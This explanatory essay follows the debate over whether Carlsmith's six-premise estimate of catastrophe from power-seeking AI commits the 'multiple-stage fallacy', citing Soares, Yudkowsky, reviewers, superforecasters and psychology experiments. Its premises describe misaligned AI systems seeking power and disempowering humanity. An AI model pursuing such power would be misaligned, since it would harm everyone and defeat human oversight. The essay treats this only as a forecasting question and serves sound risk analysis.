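Here 74% and 0.4% are the chances of passing all six stages in the easy and hard worlds. The answer is the same as before, but the forecaster doesn't have to imagine being surprised five times in a row.

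Carlsmith suggested an AI version with two steps, which estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely doom is once AGI exists. He didn't give numbers for these steps, but his published figures limit what they can be. If APS systems arrive, the chance of catastrophe is 7% on his three-premise figures and 90% on Soares's. Carlsmith can therefore give at most about an 8% chance that Soares's view is right, and only if he thinks there is no risk on every other view. That is low for a view he took so seriously, and it is a stronger reason to doubt his 5% estimate than the comparison with coin flips. He could still defend the 5%, but only with arguments about AI.

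Carlsmith didn't think any general rule about the number of stages could replace judgement about the particular case. He wrote that arguments have a kind of true conjunctiveness, and that a good formulation should show exactly as much of it as there is. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. This requires several unlikely things, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. Even here, he added, if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that the predictor had some foresight. A chief executive's detailed plan for a company is different, because the person predicting the steps can also help to bring them about.

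According to Bensinger's summary, Soares conceded that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive. But he thought Carlsmith was wrong to treat survival as something that could happen in many ways, because in his view it required several things to go right.

### The argument for survival

In the shorter of Carlsmith's "positive" versions, humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%), or if they do but aligned ones aren't much harder to build (65%), or if they are harder to build but misaligned systems don't disempower humanity (80%). The total is

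0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.8 = 95%

Each probability in the disjunctive version is 100% minus the corresponding one in the original argument, so the total has to be 100% minus the original total. This restates the same estimate, so it can't serve as an independent check. Middling probabilities also push a disjunctive estimate up, just as they push a conjunctive one down. If each chance to escape catastrophe is 50%, the probability of survival is 7 in 8 with three chances and 63 in 64 with six. Soares therefore found it "no consolation" that a 5% chance of catastrophe became a 95% chance of survival.

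Carlsmith replied that he had meant the positive version to address a different problem. Some people think scepticism is a virtue, so they put low probabilities on whatever claims they see. Asking about survival instead of doom might expose that habit in a new reader, though not in Carlsmith, who had made his versions agree.

Soares thought a real test would use a conjunctive argument for survival. He gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has all of the following:

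- at least 20 years to prepare: 50%
- a technical alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy: 75%
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it: 60%

These probabilities multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers weren't his own. He wanted to show that a person trying to be suitably uncertain could get a high risk of catastrophe by the same method that gave Carlsmith a low one. He said that anyone who trusts a conjunctive argument for catastrophe should have to reconcile it with a conjunctive argument for survival.

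Carlsmith found this helpful, but he denied that all three conditions were necessary. People might survive even if AI came within 20 years, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He also found it unclear what a probability of "needing" all three would mean, since he already gave survival some chance without them.

One way around that difficulty is to ask how likely survival is when at least one condition fails. Call this probability q, and suppose for simplicity that humanity always survives when all three conditions hold. With Soares's illustrative numbers, the chance of survival is

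0.225 + 0.775 × q

Soares's 22.5% assumes that q is zero. If q is 50%, the chance of survival is 61%. Carlsmith's 95% requires q to be about 94%, which means that humanity would nearly always survive a short timeline, a hard alignment problem or an incompetent research culture. Carlsmith's reply shows that q is above zero but gives no reason to think it is near 94%. He might instead reject the 22.5%, since Soares's illustrative numbers give only a 50% chance of having 20 years to prepare.

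The conjunctive argument for survival can also go wrong in the ways Yudkowsky described. For example, a competent research culture would make better use of the 20 years, so the conditions may not be as separate as they look. Soares never offered the argument as an estimate or claimed that counting stages could settle the question. Bensinger summarizes Soares's final position as being that a disjunctive account of survival will make the probability of survival much too high unless its author is very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and that Soares saw no evidence of this skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

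## Whether multiplying stages is a fallacy

Yudkowsky's essay on the Trump forecast also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied, defending both the estimate and the method.

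His probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, the chance he gave to his cryonics organisation going out of business covered only worlds where society hadn't collapsed first. He had also tried to adjust his later estimates to reflect success at earlier stages. If people ever managed to simulate a frozen brain, computers would probably be very cheap, so he gave little weight to the cost of running the simulation. He put the chance of physical revival without a simulation below 0.1%. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had chosen a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

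Kaufman admitted that his first version was flawed because its many categories of "other" problems together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. He fixed this in a second version, which Yudkowsky still regarded as a trick.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a better objection. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason that also made most of the later failures less likely, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Kaufman would have had to account for effects like this across about 30 probabilities. He probably missed some, though nobody has shown that including them would change his answer much.

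### The method's record

Kaufman thought two bad examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and he asked for more. As a counterexample, he said that businesses often estimate how many people will buy something by splitting the process into steps and multiplying the success rates, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can get its conditional probabilities by measuring what share of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Silver had no such data for Trump, and nobody has it for an AI takeover.

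A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that scored thousands of people's predictions about world events, recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time". The participant didn't remember anyone thinking it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection, quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, and it doesn't compare the method with others. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method is always a mistake.

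Much of the argument is about the name. The chain rule is a theorem, so using it can't be a fallacy in itself. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, joked that thinking the equation false was the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter thought the real errors were two that Yudkowsky had described, missed routes and poor conditioning, and complained that people had seized on the name without looking for the actual mistake. The name makes that easy, because a critic can point to a list of stages without finding a bad number in it.

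The same commenter gave a useful example of proper conditioning. If a team has noticed and fixed three problems only after they occurred, it is less likely to prevent the fourth. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes Carlsmith's first four premises are true when estimating the fifth should trust the world's institutions less than before.

Disjunctive estimates can err in the opposite direction, by being too high. Suppose an outcome has ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who gives each a modest-sounding 5% will get a total of 50% instead of 10%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that people rarely write these sums down. They are more likely to say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit, which makes it harder to check than Carlsmith's six numbers.

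### Correlated answers

In 2023 a LessWrong user argued that both sides had paid too much attention to routes to catastrophe that the premises miss, and too little to correlation between the premises. Like Carlsmith, the user thought most AI catastrophes would satisfy the premises. The user worried more about shared causes, especially a single belief that affects someone's estimates for several premises. For instance, somebody who expects sudden jumps in many areas of life will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that AI could take over quickly.

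The user compared a sceptic whose predictions keep failing to a trader who loses money by betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. A sensible trader would hesitate to bet against the market again on Boeing, even with new reasons each time and no idea what information the market price reflects. Similarly, a forecaster who has been wrong about three premises should defer more to the people who were right, but can't suddenly think the way they do.

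The user also converted the reviewers' probabilities for Carlsmith's premises to log-odds, which spread out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlations between premises. Most were positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. The user warned readers to put almost no trust in the statistical significance of this result.

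Even if reviewers' answers to different premises were perfectly correlated, that wouldn't show that any one reviewer had conditioned badly. An optimist might answer 30% to every premise and a pessimist 90%. Their answers would be correlated because they hold different theories, and each could have conditioned correctly on their own theory. Finding a conditioning error would require checking how much one person's answer to a later premise changes when they assume the earlier ones are true.

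The correlation does matter when a reader combines the reviewers' views. A reader might think Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to be right. Averaging their answers premise by premise and then multiplying gives 23%. Averaging their six-premise totals of 5.1% and 69% gives 37%, which is the correct figure for that reader. The first method goes wrong because it treats each premise as a separate choice between them, and so mixes Carlsmith's doubts about one premise with Soares's confidence about the next.

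### Reviewers who multiplied

Several people who used Carlsmith's premises got a lower product than they expected. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave premises 3 to 6 probabilities of 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%, and his overall product was 0.4%. He later wrote that this surprised him, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of premises had lowered his answer, even if the argument does require many things to happen. Carlsmith replied that he was also sympathetic to it.

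A small bias can produce a gap of that size. Raising each of Garfinkel's six probabilities by about 30%, so that 15% becomes 20% and 50% becomes 65%, raises their product from 0.4% to 2%. Few people could confidently say which set better described their beliefs.

Garfinkel also found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage might mean a financial crash, a leak from a laboratory or a costly political conflict, and some of these would be much stronger signs of a coming takeover than others. The right probability for premise 5 therefore depends on which disaster the forecaster has in mind. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate the chance of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed there was some ambiguity, and added that AIs might outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage".

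Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six answers, and gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason. A reader who merged the last three premises into one had expected 65% to 85% but got about 50%. Soares's real estimate was also above his six-premise product of 69%. All four differences are in the same direction, but the group is small and most of the people in it had already read about the fallacy. A gap between the product and someone's intuitive estimate also doesn't show which one is wrong.

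David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest total, 0.00002%. People sometimes mock his figure, but the bias towards middling probabilities can't explain it. Answering 50% on all six premises gives 1.6%, which is about 80,000 times higher. Thorstad's total requires answers with a geometric mean of about 8%, so a critic would have to show that he was wrong about the premises or that he conditioned very badly.

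One reader of the reviews suggested that giving a condition 100% shouldn't be more controversial than leaving it out of the argument, since the two have the same effect. For example, Carlsmith's premises don't mention that the laws of physics must keep working until 2070. If he had added ten conditions like that and given each 99% out of modesty, they would have cut his final estimate by about a tenth for no good reason.

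Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, also thought its framing biased readers. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems will disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such systems, much as a board-game player looks for positions that are nearly sure to win. The two questions are logically compatible, but readers who ask the second are less likely to overlook the number of developers. If 20 developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a dangerous deployment, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid one is about 12%.

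Carlsmith agreed that such a state was necessary and that the report could have said so more clearly. He thought a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other subjects, including the misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could still ask which states were stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe. Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%, including 90% for premise 4, so someone who has noticed the problem can use the framing without getting a low result. He would have predicted 35% to 40% for all AI-related existential catastrophes, with the extra five to ten percentage points covering routes outside the premises.

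### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting firm that grew out of the research project, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Ten of them counted as AI experts. Open Philanthropy funded the work through a $231,000 contract. The forecasters read the report and answered individually in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgements, and everyone could revise their answers a final time in May 2023.

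| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
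| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and far lower ones to the last three. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people would contain the problem. A pull towards 50% can't explain their 5% on premise 5, because any such pull would have made that answer too high.

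In the final round, the median of the forecasters' overall estimates was about five times the product of their medians for each premise. This gap doesn't necessarily support Soares, because medians don't have to multiply, even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One answers 20% and 100%, another 100% and 20%, and the third 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%.

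The product of the medians can also be higher than the overall median. In the first round, it was about three times as high. The two rounds together show no sign of a consistent bias.

Individual answers are more informative. The survey asked each forecaster whether multiplying gave a different result from a direct estimate, explained how the multiple-stage fallacy might cause a difference, and cited Soares. In the public spreadsheet from September 2022, 17 of the 21 forecasters answered clearly enough for their stated total to be compared with the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. The two matched for 13 forecasters, allowing for rounding, probably because they got their total by multiplying. Three gave a total above their product, and one gave a total below it.

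Two of the differences are very large. One AI expert's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.007%, but that forecaster's stated total was 5%. Another's multiplied to 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. Both totals exactly matched the forecaster's number for premise 5. Most likely, they answered premise 5 as a question about the future in general, without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, multiplying counted their doubts several times. This is the best evidence in the reviews that capable people make the conditioning error, though it involves only two of the 17 forecasters and rests on a guess about what they meant.

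The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's argument. Soares would expect fewer stages to produce a higher estimate, but the later deadline and the different definition of the technology could explain the whole difference.

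Carlsmith became slightly less confident after seeing the results. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their track records on short-term questions should count for a forecast running to 2070. He also thought premise 6 was largely a matter of ethics. But he accepted that superforecasters generally give lower estimates than he does, even after some study of the arguments, and he took this as a reason to be more sceptical of his own view.

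### Experiments on compound events

Psychologists have found biases in both directions. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One won if a marble drawn from a bag was red, and half the marbles were red. The other won only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48%. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from the 90% and didn't adjust far enough for the number of draws.

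People in the same experiment underestimated disjunctive events. They preferred the simple 50% bet to a bet on getting red at least once in seven draws from a bag whose contents were 10% red, even though the second bet had a 52% chance of winning.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a bias closer to the one Soares complained about. People asked to divide probability among a list of possibilities leaned towards equal shares, so their answers depended on how the researchers had drawn up the list. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Each of Carlsmith's premises has two possibilities, true or false, so equal shares would be 50% each, the middling answer that Soares warned about.

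The two findings explain Garfinkel's surprise in opposite ways. If people overestimate chains of events judged as a whole, his hunch of a couple of percent was too high and the multiplication corrected it. If people drift towards 50% on each question, his 0.4% might be too low, if the right answers are higher than the ones he gave. Soares has the same difficulty, since a person who holds several beliefs at 90% or 95% would tend to feel that the total was above 69% even if 69% were correct.

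Neither experiment closely resembles AI forecasting. The marble draws were independent and had known probabilities, so nobody could make a conditioning error. Fox and Clemen studied how people divide up a set of alternatives, not how they judge a sequence of events in which each changes the odds of the next. The experiments give good reason to compare a product of stage probabilities with a direct estimate, but not to always favor the same one when they differ.

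### Later uses of the charge

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the same method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and got an even lower number, 0.4%, by multiplying ten conditional probabilities. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all human work at or below human cost. They gave 60% to the necessary algorithms, 40% to AIs that learn faster than humans, 16% to low enough running costs, 60% to cheap, capable robots and 46% to a huge expansion of chips and power. They also estimated a 38% chance that none of five possible setbacks, including regulation, war and pandemics, would derail the schedule.

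One LessWrong commenter objected that anyone who multiplies six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of badly underestimating the answer. The commenter supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, and multiplied these to get 8%. In doing so, the commenter used the same method they were objecting to, and ignored the possibility that an overestimate at one stage will offset an underestimate at another.

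The individual estimates are a better target for criticism than the multiplication. The AI-assisted proofs and longer software tasks of 2026 make the 60% for algorithms look low, and perhaps the 40% for learning as well. But raising both to 100% brings the total only to 1.7%. If running costs also fall far enough, the total reaches 10%. The stages' shared causes then become important, because AI that cheap and capable would attract enormous investment in chips and robots and could help design them. Raising the chip and robot stages to 90% each gives 31%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could defend lower numbers, especially for robots, but they would have to defend them for a world that already has such AI.

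Carlsmith's estimate came up again in August 2025, in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a LessWrong post about people who try to reduce AI risk through modest changes at AI companies. Yudkowsky criticized the 5% as a result of the multiple-stage fallacy, and said it included only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the 80% was actually for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower claim about a more demanding kind of AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

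The commenter's own figure was about 90%. Someone who thought the incentives were already obvious offered to bet, and suggested more than $1 billion in annual spending as the test. The commenter agreed that people would pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system, but thought some other design might be more competitive by the time anyone could build one. On reflection, the commenter moved to about 95%. Using 95% in Carlsmith's calculation raises his total from 5.1% to 6.1%.

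The commenter still thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that AI could easily take over without strong incentives to build APS systems. This objection concerns routes to takeover that Carlsmith's stages leave out, rather than middling probabilities or poor conditioning. Carlsmith had allowed a percentage point or two for all such routes, so the objection depends on whether he should have allowed much more.
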